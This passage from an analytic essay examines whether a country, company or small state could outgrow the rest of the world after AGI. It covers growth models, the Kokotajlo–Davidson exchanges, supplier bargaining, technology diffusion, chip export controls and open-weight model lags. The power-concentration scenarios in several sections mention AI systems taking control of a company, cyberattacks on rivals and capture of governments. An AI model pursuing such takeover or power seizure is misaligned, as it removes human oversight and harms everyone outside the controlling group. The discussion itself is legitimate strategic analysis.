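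Suppose the economies of 60 and 40 published all their research, so that each one's growth rate depended on their combined output of 100. Both would start by growing at 5 per cent a year, faster than either could alone, and their shares of output would stay at 60 and 40 per cent however fast they grew. The leader's time lead would shrink from nearly seven years to eight months by the time their combined output had grown tenfold, and it would keep shrinking towards zero. In the closed case, by contrast, the time lead stayed the same while the size lead exploded.

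Kokotajlo's split of 10 and 90 per cent lies between these extremes, much closer to full sharing. If a tenth of the leader's initial growth came from its own private research and the rest from research that both economies could use, its share would rise from 60 per cent to only about 62 per cent once the combined economy had grown tenfold, and to about 64 per cent once it had grown a hundredfold. The lead would still grow, but far too slowly to produce dominance.

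### What survives the correction

Kokotajlo still thinks that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough to dominate, and that technology projects today quite often have leads of that length. He no longer thinks that a project could easily keep such a lead while the whole field accelerates. A leader could attract more talent and investment than its rivals, collect more data from its users and lobby for rules that kept competitors out. But these advantages would have to be very strong to outweigh the effect of shared progress.

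A reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky". The question is a good one because an army fights with the weapons it has, and being only weeks away from building its enemy's weapons doesn't help if the war ends first. But when most progress is public, the leader's lead in ideas also grows slowly, so measuring the lead this way only slightly strengthens the case that it could dominate.

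If research speeds up while people leak and steal it at roughly today's rate, a project could accumulate many more secret discoveries before its rivals obtained them. Kokotajlo thinks this probably makes a decisive advantage more likely than it was in earlier accelerations, but he doesn't know whether it would offset the shrinking time lead.

The correction also matters less if research is concentrated in one place. Kokotajlo guesses that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, though he doesn't derive this figure from his model. He expects the company to take control of its government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it, and he usually assumes that AI systems would already have taken control of the company.

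Paul Christiano, whose picture of gradual progress Kokotajlo had started from, doubted that a company could get so far ahead but thought a major power might. He agreed that such a power could pull ahead in technology and eventually "win a war handily", and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. This distinction fits the growth model. A company that takes nine-tenths of its ideas from public research can't use them to pull ahead of the rest of the world. A large country or bloc that made most of its own discoveries and kept them secret would be much more like the closed economy that started at 60.

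## Could one country or company out-produce everyone else combined?

Countries buy one another's machines, use one another's inventions and depend on one another's raw materials, so no large economy is closed in the way the growth formula assumes. Tom Davidson addressed this problem in his August 2025 Forethought essay on whether one country could peacefully outgrow all the others. He left aside the possibility that rivals would use force to stop it, and called his conclusions tentative.

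### Why the leader needs more than half

If the United States and Britain trade extensively, each benefits from the other's goods and ideas, so their growth depends on the size of their combined economy. Superexponential growth then favours the biggest trading bloc, which may not include the biggest country.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the whole world gained AGI at the same moment and the United States then stopped trading, everyone else could keep trading as a single economy three times its size. With n equal to 2 and the same k as before, the American economy would at first grow by 1.25 per cent a year and the rest of the world by 3.75 per cent. After 25 years, the American share of world output would fall from 25 to about 3 per cent.

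A leader with 60 per cent of world output, by contrast, could refuse all trade and still pull away, like the closed economy that started at 60 per cent. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

He doubts that a country with a quarter of world output could trade its way to a majority. Its bargaining strength would depend on how it would fare without a deal, and without one its share would shrink towards zero. The natural deal would divide the gains from trade so that every country kept its existing share. Forethought also points out that the United States has traded for the past hundred years without reaching a majority.

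The threshold applies only if everyone outside the leading country trades as one bloc. If the rest of the world split into two closed blocs of equal size, a leader with just over a third of world output would be larger than either. The threshold also applies only if all economies turn output into growth equally well. A country with a quarter of world output could still win under the rule for enzyme-making replicators if it was more than three times as efficient as the rest. If only one country had AGI, it might be that efficient for a while.

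Davidson finds it plausible that the leading AI country would come to produce more than half of world output. If the United States gained on the rest of the world as much as Britain did between 1500 and 1900, it would end up with over 70 per cent of world output. China would end up with two-thirds under the same assumption. Britain took four centuries and started from about 1 per cent, so the comparison shows only that a country's share can change greatly.

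A bloc led by the United States already produces just over half of world output. Davidson's figures are roughly 25 per cent for the United States, 15 for the European Union, 4 for Japan, 3 for Britain, 2 for Canada and 1.5 for Australia, which add up to 50.5 per cent. His list omits South Korea and Taiwan, so the actual share is somewhat higher. Without the European Union, the bloc would be far below half. Its members might also hesitate for fear that some of them would later break away and outgrow the others.

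In discussing the essay with Davidson, Kokotajlo weighted output by how useful it would be for further growth, rather than using plain GDP. By that measure, a country with a third of world GDP and most of the world's robot factories might already be over the threshold.

### The cost of going it alone

The growth formula treats output as a single quantity, but an economy needs specific goods, and no country makes all of them. Advanced chips are the standard example. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make chips for much of the world. If the United States cut itself off, it would have to work out how to build ASML's machines for itself before it could make more of these chips.

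Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade would do great economic damage, and imagines that it might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But if every country lost the same proportion, a leader with 60 per cent of world output would keep that share and still be on course to outgrow the rest.

However, the losses might not be equal. If the leader's output fell to a third of its earlier level and everyone else's fell only to a half, the two sides would produce the same amount. So besides a majority of world output, the leader needs to be about as good as its rivals at replacing lost suppliers.

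Davidson also argues that the loss could be brief. An economy that doubled every year would recover from a two-thirds fall in about 19 months, and one that doubled every week would recover in 11 days. A government might accept that in return for permanent dominance. But if it cut off trade early in the industrial explosion, when output might take four years to double, recovery would take more than six years. Voters might not tolerate a collapse far deeper than the Great Depression for that long. The loss would also slow growth if growth depended on the size of the economy.

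The essay compares this sudden break with two other paths. Under open trade, all countries grow together and the leader never outgrows the rest. Under gradual decoupling, the leader replaces its foreign suppliers a few at a time. Its output grows more slowly than it would with full trade but never falls, and the rest of the world slows down more. Davidson finds gradual decoupling especially plausible. The leader would avoid a collapse, but other countries would have years of warning, which they could use to replace American suppliers or stop supplying essential parts themselves.

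A leader that produced more than half of the world's output might only have to threaten to end trade. It could then offer terms that left it on course to outgrow everyone else. Other countries might accept, because refusing would make them poorer and they would fall behind either way. The leader would lose less than they would if trade ended, so it could hold out for better terms.

This reasoning assumes that each side negotiates as a single party. But American firms would make most of the sales, and each would profit from deals that also taught foreign buyers how to make the product. As Forethought notes, the government would have to ban such deals or charge foreigners for what they learned, which would take "a lot of very impressive coordination".

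### What an indispensable supplier could demand

Davidson later raised another difficulty in his exchange with Kokotajlo. Suppose one company reached superintelligence first and its AI systems worked with ASML to design much better chipmaking machines. It isn't clear which company would keep the profits. ASML could refuse a poor offer, wait six months for the runner-up to develop similar AI and deal with the runner-up instead. If the leader tried to do without ASML, the runner-up could work with ASML and narrow the gap. The leader might therefore have to give its suppliers so much of the gains that it no longer outgrew them.

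Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent system would get around this. It could steal ASML's data, buy the company, bribe its staff to leave or pay its suppliers to switch sides, and then build its own machines within six months. Davidson replied that ASML already expects hackers and keeps important knowledge in its employees' heads and on offline computers. He added that ASML's factories were built from many years of its suppliers' output, and that paying those suppliers more would not make them produce the same amount at once.

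They came closer to agreeing about timing. Davidson conceded that if the leader could stop anyone else from developing superintelligence for several years, ASML would have no other buyer to wait for. A supplier's bargaining power therefore depends on how soon a second buyer appears, and competition among AI companies would strengthen that power considerably.

ASML is hard to replace at present. Shilov (2026) reports in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* that it had a record $13 billion quarter, that demand will probably exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and that customers are already trying to secure orders for 2030. Yet ASML receives only a small part of what AI companies spend. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 16 times ASML's revenue. A supplier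 that hopes to keep its customers for decades has reason not to charge all it can. It would have much less reason if it expected those customers to make it obsolete.

ASML sold nothing in Europe, its home region, in 2026, according to *ASML says it sold 'absolutely nothing' in Europe in 2026* (Shilov, 2026). Europe could therefore withhold ASML's machines from others far more easily than it could use them to make its own advanced chips.

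A supplier also has to deal with governments. *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) reports that analysts expect ASML to remain dominant despite China's efforts to build its own lithography machines, unless the US government intervenes. If they are right, the US government can do more damage to ASML than Chinese competitors can. ASML might get a good price from an American AI company, but the US government might not let it sell to anyone else.

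### Factories on foreign soil

An AI system that can design a better robot still needs factories, materials and, at first, human workers to build it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Forethought therefore expects American AI companies to earn the most by selling their services abroad. In its example, American AI systems tell German workers how to use existing German machines to build advanced robots.

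If one American company had a monopoly, it could charge so much that it kept most of the gains. If several competed, the German firms might keep most of them. Either way, the robots would be in Germany and would build the next generation there. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI. The American government could ban the sales, but American companies would lose a lot of revenue and might lose the business to Chinese AI companies.

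American companies might eventually buy the foreign factories, but output from a factory in Germany would still count as German GDP, and Germany could tax it. Suppose that the United States produces 30 per cent of world output, and that American owners receive 40 per cent of everything produced elsewhere as profit. If foreigners own nothing in the United States, Americans receive 58 per cent of world income before foreign taxes. If other governments tax those profits at 30 per cent, the American share falls to just under half, so ordinary tax rates could determine whether the leader has a majority of world income.

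Kokotajlo doubted that the location of the factories would matter. European colonisers built mines, plantations and railways in Africa, the Americas and India, often through what looked like peaceful trade, and Europe still benefited most. But colonial governments usually made the laws and collected the taxes there. The comparison therefore works best if the leader also gains political control over its trading partners, which goes beyond the peaceful growth that Davidson set out to examine.

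Kokotajlo also questioned what Germany could buy with its tax revenue. He argued that the leading company would keep its best AI for itself and sell the second-best, and that it could refuse to sell anything that might help a customer catch up. Davidson thought that countries with plenty of money would be able to buy advanced AI and machinery. Davidson is more likely to be right if at least two companies sell them, because a company that refused would lose business to a competitor.

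### A company against the rest of the world

A company starts much smaller than a large country, but its managers can turn down any deal that would help the rest of the world keep up. A government has to restrain thousands of firms to do the same. Davidson thinks it unlikely that a company could outgrow everyone else, but calls the idea "strikingly plausible".

The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and making a burst of rapid progress. Its superior demonstrations would attract investment, which it could use to buy most of the world's AI chips. It could also lobby for rules that favoured it, or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks. It would fight antitrust cases and try to make the government too dependent on its services to interfere.

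AI would by then do far more thinking than all the people in the world, so the monopolist would control nearly all cognitive labour, but it would still have very few factories. Davidson estimates the world's stock of productive physical capital at $400 trillion, about four times annual world output. No company could buy half of that. Even spending $1 trillion a year, more than the American government spends on physical capital, would add little to the company's share.

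The company would therefore have to build machines that built more machines before a rival caught up in AI. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months left. If that capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion belonging to everyone else. It would be only $256 trillion after eight months, so the company would overtake the rest of the world during the last month.

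These amounts are at the original prices, and the calculation assumes that the rest of the world adds almost nothing to its own stock in the meantime. That's reasonable for nine months at today's growth rates, but less so over several years.

The result depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting capital:

| Starting capital | Doublings needed to reach $400 trillion | If it doubles monthly | If it doubles every three months | If it doubles yearly |
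|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | 10.6 | 11 months | 2.7 years | 10.6 years |
| $1 trillion | 8.6 | 9 months | 2.2 years | 8.6 years |
| $2 trillion | 7.6 | 8 months | 1.9 years | 7.6 years |

Davidson expected physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI, in line with Binder's estimate. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months, so he thought the company probably wouldn't out-produce everyone else combined.

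He later added a note to the essay saying that he had started from the wrong stage of AI development. He had assumed that the company's chance would end when its rivals developed AGI too. They would own far more factories, so in their next doubling they would build more machines than the company ever had. They would learn more from building them, so their technology would overtake the company's, and their capital would then grow faster.

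That reasoning treats manufacturing experience as the main limit on progress. A company with much smarter AI might learn more from each machine it built and could improve its designs with every generation. A rival that built a huge number of machines at once would have fewer chances to correct its mistakes. Davidson now thinks the race would continue until the intelligence explosion in software ended and the rivals' AI became about as good as the company's. By then the company would have had more powerful AI and more time to experiment with robots.

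In the most plausible scenarios Davidson considered after this revision, the company has a lead of about six months and $250 billion of physical capital, which at first doubles every month. If the doubling time stayed at a month, it would have only $16 trillion after six months. To reach $400 trillion in that time, each doubling would have to be about 13 per cent shorter than the last, and the final ones would take roughly a week. Davidson would still bet against this, though less confidently than before.

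The company might not need so much capital. Much of the world's capital would be of little use for building robots, so a smaller stock made up entirely of robot factories could grow faster than everyone else's. But the company would get started much sooner with help from established manufacturers, who could ask for a share of the proceeds. Its own government would also have strong security reasons to step in, because a company that could build robots on this scale could build weapons too.

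### Could a small state do it?

Kokotajlo went further than Davidson and argued that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need a head start of years, or perhaps only months, in the intelligence explosion, and other countries would have to refrain from attacking it or imposing a severe trade embargo.

His example was Israel with a six-month lead. He first gave it 5 per cent of the world's computing power, then noticed that the United States would have more than ten times as much and would probably catch up quickly. He kept the six-month lead as an assumption but admitted it was unlikely. Israel would sell software, drugs, films, games and advice to the whole world and spend the proceeds on minerals and other materials. It would convert its factories to make robots, which would build better factories. By the time the United States was building its first advanced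 robots, Israel would have large numbers of much better ones.

A country with 1 per cent of world output would have to double its output 6.6 times to match everyone else combined, even if their output stayed the same. At one doubling a year, that would take more than six years. To do it in six months, the country would have to double its output about every four weeks. It could use export earnings to import machines as well as building its own, but it would still need to grow extremely fast.

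Kokotajlo considered such growth possible because he expected the intelligence and industrial explosions to overlap. He put the chance that superintelligent systems could design and build something like self-replicating nanotechnology in under three months, using laboratories around the world for experiments, at between 5 and 50 per cent. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 per cent, but was less confident than Kokotajlo that physical capital would double in under three months so soon after the software explosion. If reaching that speed took years, other countries would have time to obtain similar AI.

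Davidson also asked why Israel as a whole would pull ahead. An Israeli AI company would have most of its customers and suppliers abroad, so its success would help many foreign firms as well as Israeli ones. Israel would outgrow the world only if the company did so by itself, or if the government took control and directed the new technology into Israeli factories. Kokotajlo had imagined the company and the government cooperating closely, though he thought the company might not need this. The small-state case is therefore largely the company case with a friendly government that would be less likely to intervene.

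### The AI companies in late 2026

Davidson called $1 trillion a generous assumption for the company's starting capital. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reports that five companies together expected to come close to that in 2026, with capital investments of up to $828 billion. The five were Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI. Amazon alone accounted for $220 billion, close to the $250 billion in Davidson's revised scenario. Several banks expect capital spending on AI to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

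Little of this money buys machines that could build more machines. Much of it goes into data centres and chips, which would help a company win a monopoly on AI but couldn't produce their own replacements without the factories of many other firms. The stock is also small by world standards. Fitzgerald puts the lifetime capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at just over $2 trillion, or 0.5 per cent of Davidson's $400 trillion. The money is also running short, as four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's article spent more on capital in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

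The specialist AI developers are smaller still. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A full year at that rate would bring in $68 billion, less than 0.1 per cent of world output. OpenAI told investors that its revenue for the quarter was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

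Anthropic's revenue had been $1.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier, so it was doubling every three and a third months. By the third quarter of 2026, the doubling time had lengthened to more than five months. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue did not change in the two months to the end of November.

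Anthropic's spending commitments, which total about $895 billion, look more like Davidson's scenario. Most of that is for computing and infrastructure, but the company had only $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the commitments depend on conditions or come with rights to terminate, and some payments run until 2045. Because the commitments are promises to pay over many years, they don't give Anthropic $1 trillion of capital that it could start doubling.

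The same accounts show how much a fast-growing AI company can depend on the owners of physical equipment. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit in the second. It blamed the loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which cost far more than capacity under its long-term contracts. A company trying to outgrow the world in nine months would also need factories and materials at short notice, and their owners could charge a premium for them.

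Davidson's scenario begins with a monopoly that no company has. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Nolan suggests competitors' price cuts may have been responsible. As long as several companies offer comparable AI, a German manufacturer or a Dutch toolmaker can turn one down and buy from another.

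## Would rivals catch up by copying?

*Technological diffusion* is the spread of technology to others, whether by sale, publication, imitation, hiring or theft. For example, a German manufacturer that pays for an American AI system's advice on building robots gets the robots and some idea of how to make more. Of the objections to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson finds diffusion the hardest to answer. Followers only have to copy discoveries that the leader had to make for itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed.

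In the growth model, the leader pulled away when the two economies were closed to each other, but the split between them never changed when they shared all their research. Diffusion also determines which of these cases two economies resemble.

### How technology reaches rivals

Most technology spreads through ordinary sales. AI companies sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. The customer never receives the model but may learn from its answers how to design a better chip or robot.

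Chip sales are the most expensive channel for a leader to close. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed AI chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. At that rate, the halt would cost Nvidia nearly $10 billion a year in sales.

Buyers may also find another seller. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, costs half as much to use as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At launch it scored 55 on a widely used index, compared with 58 for Opus (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If American companies stopped selling to Germany, German firms could still buy AI elsewhere.

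Selling access to a model also lets rivals train on its answers, which is called *distillation*. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which draws on reporting by The Information, Anthropic and OpenAI began to police distillation much more aggressively in September 2026. Chinese researchers say that the newest American models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. These measures probably cost little revenue, although honest customers who look suspicious would get a worse product. They can't stop distillation completely, because paying customers need good answers and rivals can train on those answers.

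Even an announcement can help rivals. When OpenAI presented o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that the model's scores rose with the computing power spent on each answer. Davidson thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training methods to make its R1 model. A leader could publish less without directly losing sales, but impressive demonstrations attract customers and investors.

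Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with enough chips can run it. A government could forbid its own companies to do this, but it couldn't stop foreign ones. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese.

A rival can buy a physical product and take it apart. Davidson considers it unrealistic to stop another country from obtaining a single copy of a phone, chip or robot. The leader could prevent this only by not selling the product, which would mean losing the income from it. But taking a product apart reveals more about how it works than about how to manufacture it. Very few companies can make the advanced chips in phones that anyone can buy.

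Employees know a lot that isn't visible in the product, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs. A leader could pay them more to stay or restrict where they work next. If it also stopped hiring foreigners, it would lose recruits, and Anthropic counts America's ability to attract the world's best scientists among the country's strengths.

That leaves spying and hacking. Better security costs money and can slow research down, but it doesn't require a company to turn customers away. Guarding against theft would therefore be a leader's cheapest option, and restricting trade would be much more expensive.

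### Would copying speed up as much as invention?

Kokotajlo doubted that any of these channels would work fast enough. In his exchange with Davidson, he repeated his 2019 argument that people leak and spy at human speed, and extended it to copying. If China's technology advanced at 100 times the normal rate, foreign engineers would still need about as long as they do now to buy a new Chinese product, understand it and change their own factories. If that took six months, China would have made 50 years' worth of normal progress by then. To stay only six months' worth of normal progress behind, the engineers would have to finish in under two days.

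Davidson replied that anything that speeds up invention should speed up copying at least as much. A copier starts with clues, such as the product itself, and so has less to work out than the inventor did.

Davidson and Kokotajlo were imagining different situations. In Davidson's, both sides had superintelligent AI, while in Kokotajlo's only one did. Kokotajlo then agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil each had their own superintelligent workforce, copying might also go almost 100 times faster, but he didn't expect them to have one in time.

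Some evidence suggests that AI speeds up copying even when it isn't the best available. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 with GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. Developers of the Firefox browser had published repairs for security flaws but had not yet sent them to users. GLM-5.3 used the repairs to work out how to attack six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. This supports Davidson's point about clues, but GLM-5.3 was only months behind the best models at today's pace of progress. A model months behind during an intelligence explosion would be at a much greater disadvantage.

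Davidson suggested that German firms could use Chinese AI if they couldn't get American AI. Kokotajlo answered with figures from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. By the time research in that scenario is running 100 times faster, the AI of a project six months behind still hasn't matched the best human researchers. That AI would copy products faster than people could, but far less than 100 times faster. Even if copying took only a month or two, the copied product would probably be obsolete by then.

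Davidson largely conceded this point. He estimated that six months of such an explosion would amount to a millionfold difference in *effective compute*, or computing power adjusted for software improvements. That might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times faster and are much cleverer. He thought it quite plausible that Germany, using Chinese AI, would then be too slow to catch up.

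All this depends on research accelerating a hundredfold. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was roughly a doubling, and at that speed a six-month lag equals only a year of progress at the earlier rate.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed less about spying. Kokotajlo pointed out that once AI systems do the research, no employees will know the secrets and no human spy will be able to join the team. He also expected that an actor with better AI would be much harder to hack. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but thought they accounted for only a small part of how technology spreads. He thought OpenAI's rivals had probably learned more from OpenAI selling o1 and publishing about it than from any spy, though he acknowledged that spies might be unusually important in AI. Kokotajlo accepted that the leading companies would produce and sell their technology abroad.

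Even if there were only one American AI developer, its incentives would depend on what it sold. If it invented all the new products itself, it would want to stop German customers from using its AI to copy them. If it only sold AI to other firms, a German copier would be as good a customer as an American inventor, so the American government would have to step in to protect the inventor.

Finally, Davidson argued that a software explosion must eventually slow down. The followers' AI would then become about as good as the leader's. If factories still had many years of rapid growth ahead, the followers could use that time to copy the leader's machines. Kokotajlo conceded that in this case the followers might catch up, or nearly. But he expected the industrial explosion to overlap with the software explosion, so that the leader would own more than half of the world's useful production before its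 six-month lead ran out.

Davidson accepted that a leader in that position could outgrow everyone else but, as in the Israeli example, he was less confident that factories would multiply fast enough for a leader to reach it. Much of the disagreement about copying is therefore about how fast factories can double. A six-month delay puts a follower much further behind if factories double every month than if they double every year.

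### How far behind the followers are now

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier models had similar lags on release, from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1.

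The gap is larger in some fields. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests probably measure the gap better.

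These figures may understate the lead, because the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The figures may also overstate how far behind China is, since Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models closed.

Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, compared with about three in October 2025. If AI progress has sped up since then, as METR's work suggests, a lag of three or four months now represents a bigger difference in what the models can do than it did before.

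Computing power is much harder to copy than a model. A rival that downloaded Kimi in full would still need the chips to run it. If two countries had the same model and one had 25 times as much computing power, it could run 25 times as many AI workers.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, its American counterpart. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. By these estimates, the gap in new chips is widening even though Chinese models remain only months behind.

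Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power it could use, and from that how many chips it held. They concluded that it had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

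Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this rented capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026. That is 12 times the capacity of the site in Inner Mongolia, but slightly less than that of Colossus 2 alone. It also forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but that was before the United States moved to restrict the practice.

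RAND points out that a country can close the gap in model quality and still lag in infrastructure or deployment, meaning how widely its economy uses AI. China may do better on deployment than on chips. Parekh notes that Chinese models led usage in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models. Anthropic accepts that if China adopted AI faster than its rivals, that could outweigh its weaker models.

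### Keeping the lead on purpose

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though not consistently. In January 2026 it eased the rules for Nvidia's H200, letting officials consider each export application separately. Some companies had also found ways around the controls. Anthropic cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Renting chips in other countries was legal because the law covered chip sales but not remote access.

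The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said that a new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to obtain one (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

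The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. At the same time, BIS formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had stopped enforcing in May 2025. That rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system and controlled the export of some model weights.

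The controls seem to have slowed Chinese hardware more than Chinese models. Executives at Chinese AI companies say a shortage of computing power is holding them back, and Somala and Bye think the controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up with Nvidia. Yet after four years of restrictions, the best Chinese models are only a few months behind.

Anthropic blames this on smuggling, rented chips and distillation. The explanation is plausible, at least for Moonshot. Parekh reports that the vast majority of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came through data centres outside China, and that these chips were vital to training its Kimi K3 model.

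All three routes are now closing, so if Anthropic's explanation is right, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027. According to Parekh, DeepSeek researchers discussed this among themselves in October 2026 and estimated that the gap could grow to nine months, from about three to six, if distillation became impossible. That would be a substantial increase, but less than Anthropic hopes for.

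In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States closes the loopholes, and its best models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, with the lead still growing. Laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, so China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States does nothing more, and Chinese models stay a few months behind. Cheap Chinese AI then spreads through much of the world, running on Huawei's and Alibaba's data centres.

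Anthropic uses the scenarios to support a policy, and it doesn't show how it arrived at a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also competes with Chinese companies that charge less, so it would benefit commercially from the measures it recommends. If the lead is that long and output doubles every year, the leader would produce two to four times as much as an otherwise equal rival.

Anthropic wants the United States to sell AI as widely as possible outside China. American allies would then receive much of the technology, so even Anthropic's preferred scenario doesn't have one country outgrowing all the others. If anyone does outgrow the rest, Davidson thinks it will most likely be a bloc of the United States and its allies that shares AI internally but keeps it from China. He sees the controls on chips as an early form of this policy. To outgrow everyone alone, the United States would have to cut off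 friendly democracies too, which many Americans would oppose. Davidson thinks such a cutoff might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the government.

### Countries far from the frontier

Most countries don't build advanced AI and would have to import it. In 2026 the grant-maker Coefficient Giving published an analysis of what would happen to these countries if AI greatly accelerated growth in the leading economies, including China's. History suggests that copying may not be enough for them to catch up. Income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today, even though Mali has had two centuries to copy British technology.

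The analysis treats an economy as a large set of tasks, each done by either people or machines:

Y = (K/f)ᶠ × (L/(1−f))¹⁻ᶠ

Here Y is output, K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and f is the share of tasks that machines do. As f rises, output depends more on machines, which an economy can build quickly, and less on workers, so growth speeds up. In the central scenario, the leading economies take 15 years to automate every task, and by then they are growing at 18 per cent a year. Poorer countries follow the same path ten years later.

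Poor countries would automate later because firms automate a task only when a machine is cheaper than a worker. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a $65,000 worker in Seattle, but not if it replaces a $2,000 worker in Lilongwe, Malawi. If machines are ten times as expensive relative to workers in a poor country as in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, automation would make sense there 3.3 halvings, or about ten years, later. Poor countries also face higher interest rates and less reliable electricity, and more of their work is physical, which AI does less well.

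Past technologies suggest a similar delay. The economists Comin and Mestieri found that the internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones. Widespread use can take longer. Smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

After 25 years, the ten-year delay leaves average income in the developing world at about a fifth of what it would have been without one. The poorer countries have missed ten years of growth at 18 per cent, which would have multiplied their income about fivefold. Shortening the delay by one year would be worth $42.6 trillion in today's terms, more than a third of the world's annual output, to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China.

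Those numbers depend on machines taking over physical work as well as office work, and most economists expect AI to add far less to growth. If robots remained poor at physical work, developing countries could specialise in it and might do quite well. AI could also shorten the delay by supplying skills a country lacks, such as chemical engineering in Nigeria.

The delay could also be longer than ten years, or never end. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many countries still haven't fully adopted electricity, so it is optimistic to assume they will eventually automate everything. According to the analysis, he is right, and this would make the gap larger.

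A slow start in poorer countries would leave the leader with fewer serious competitors, but it wouldn't give any one country a majority of world output. The analysis starts from an average income of $4,200 for the 5.4 billion people in those countries, or about a fifth of world output in total. Without their output, the American share of the remainder would rise from a quarter to just under a third. China, Europe and the other rich economies would still produce more than twice as much as the United States.

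## What happened to the great leads of the past?

Davidson thinks a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, no country has ever had that much. China came closest, with a third of world output in 1820.

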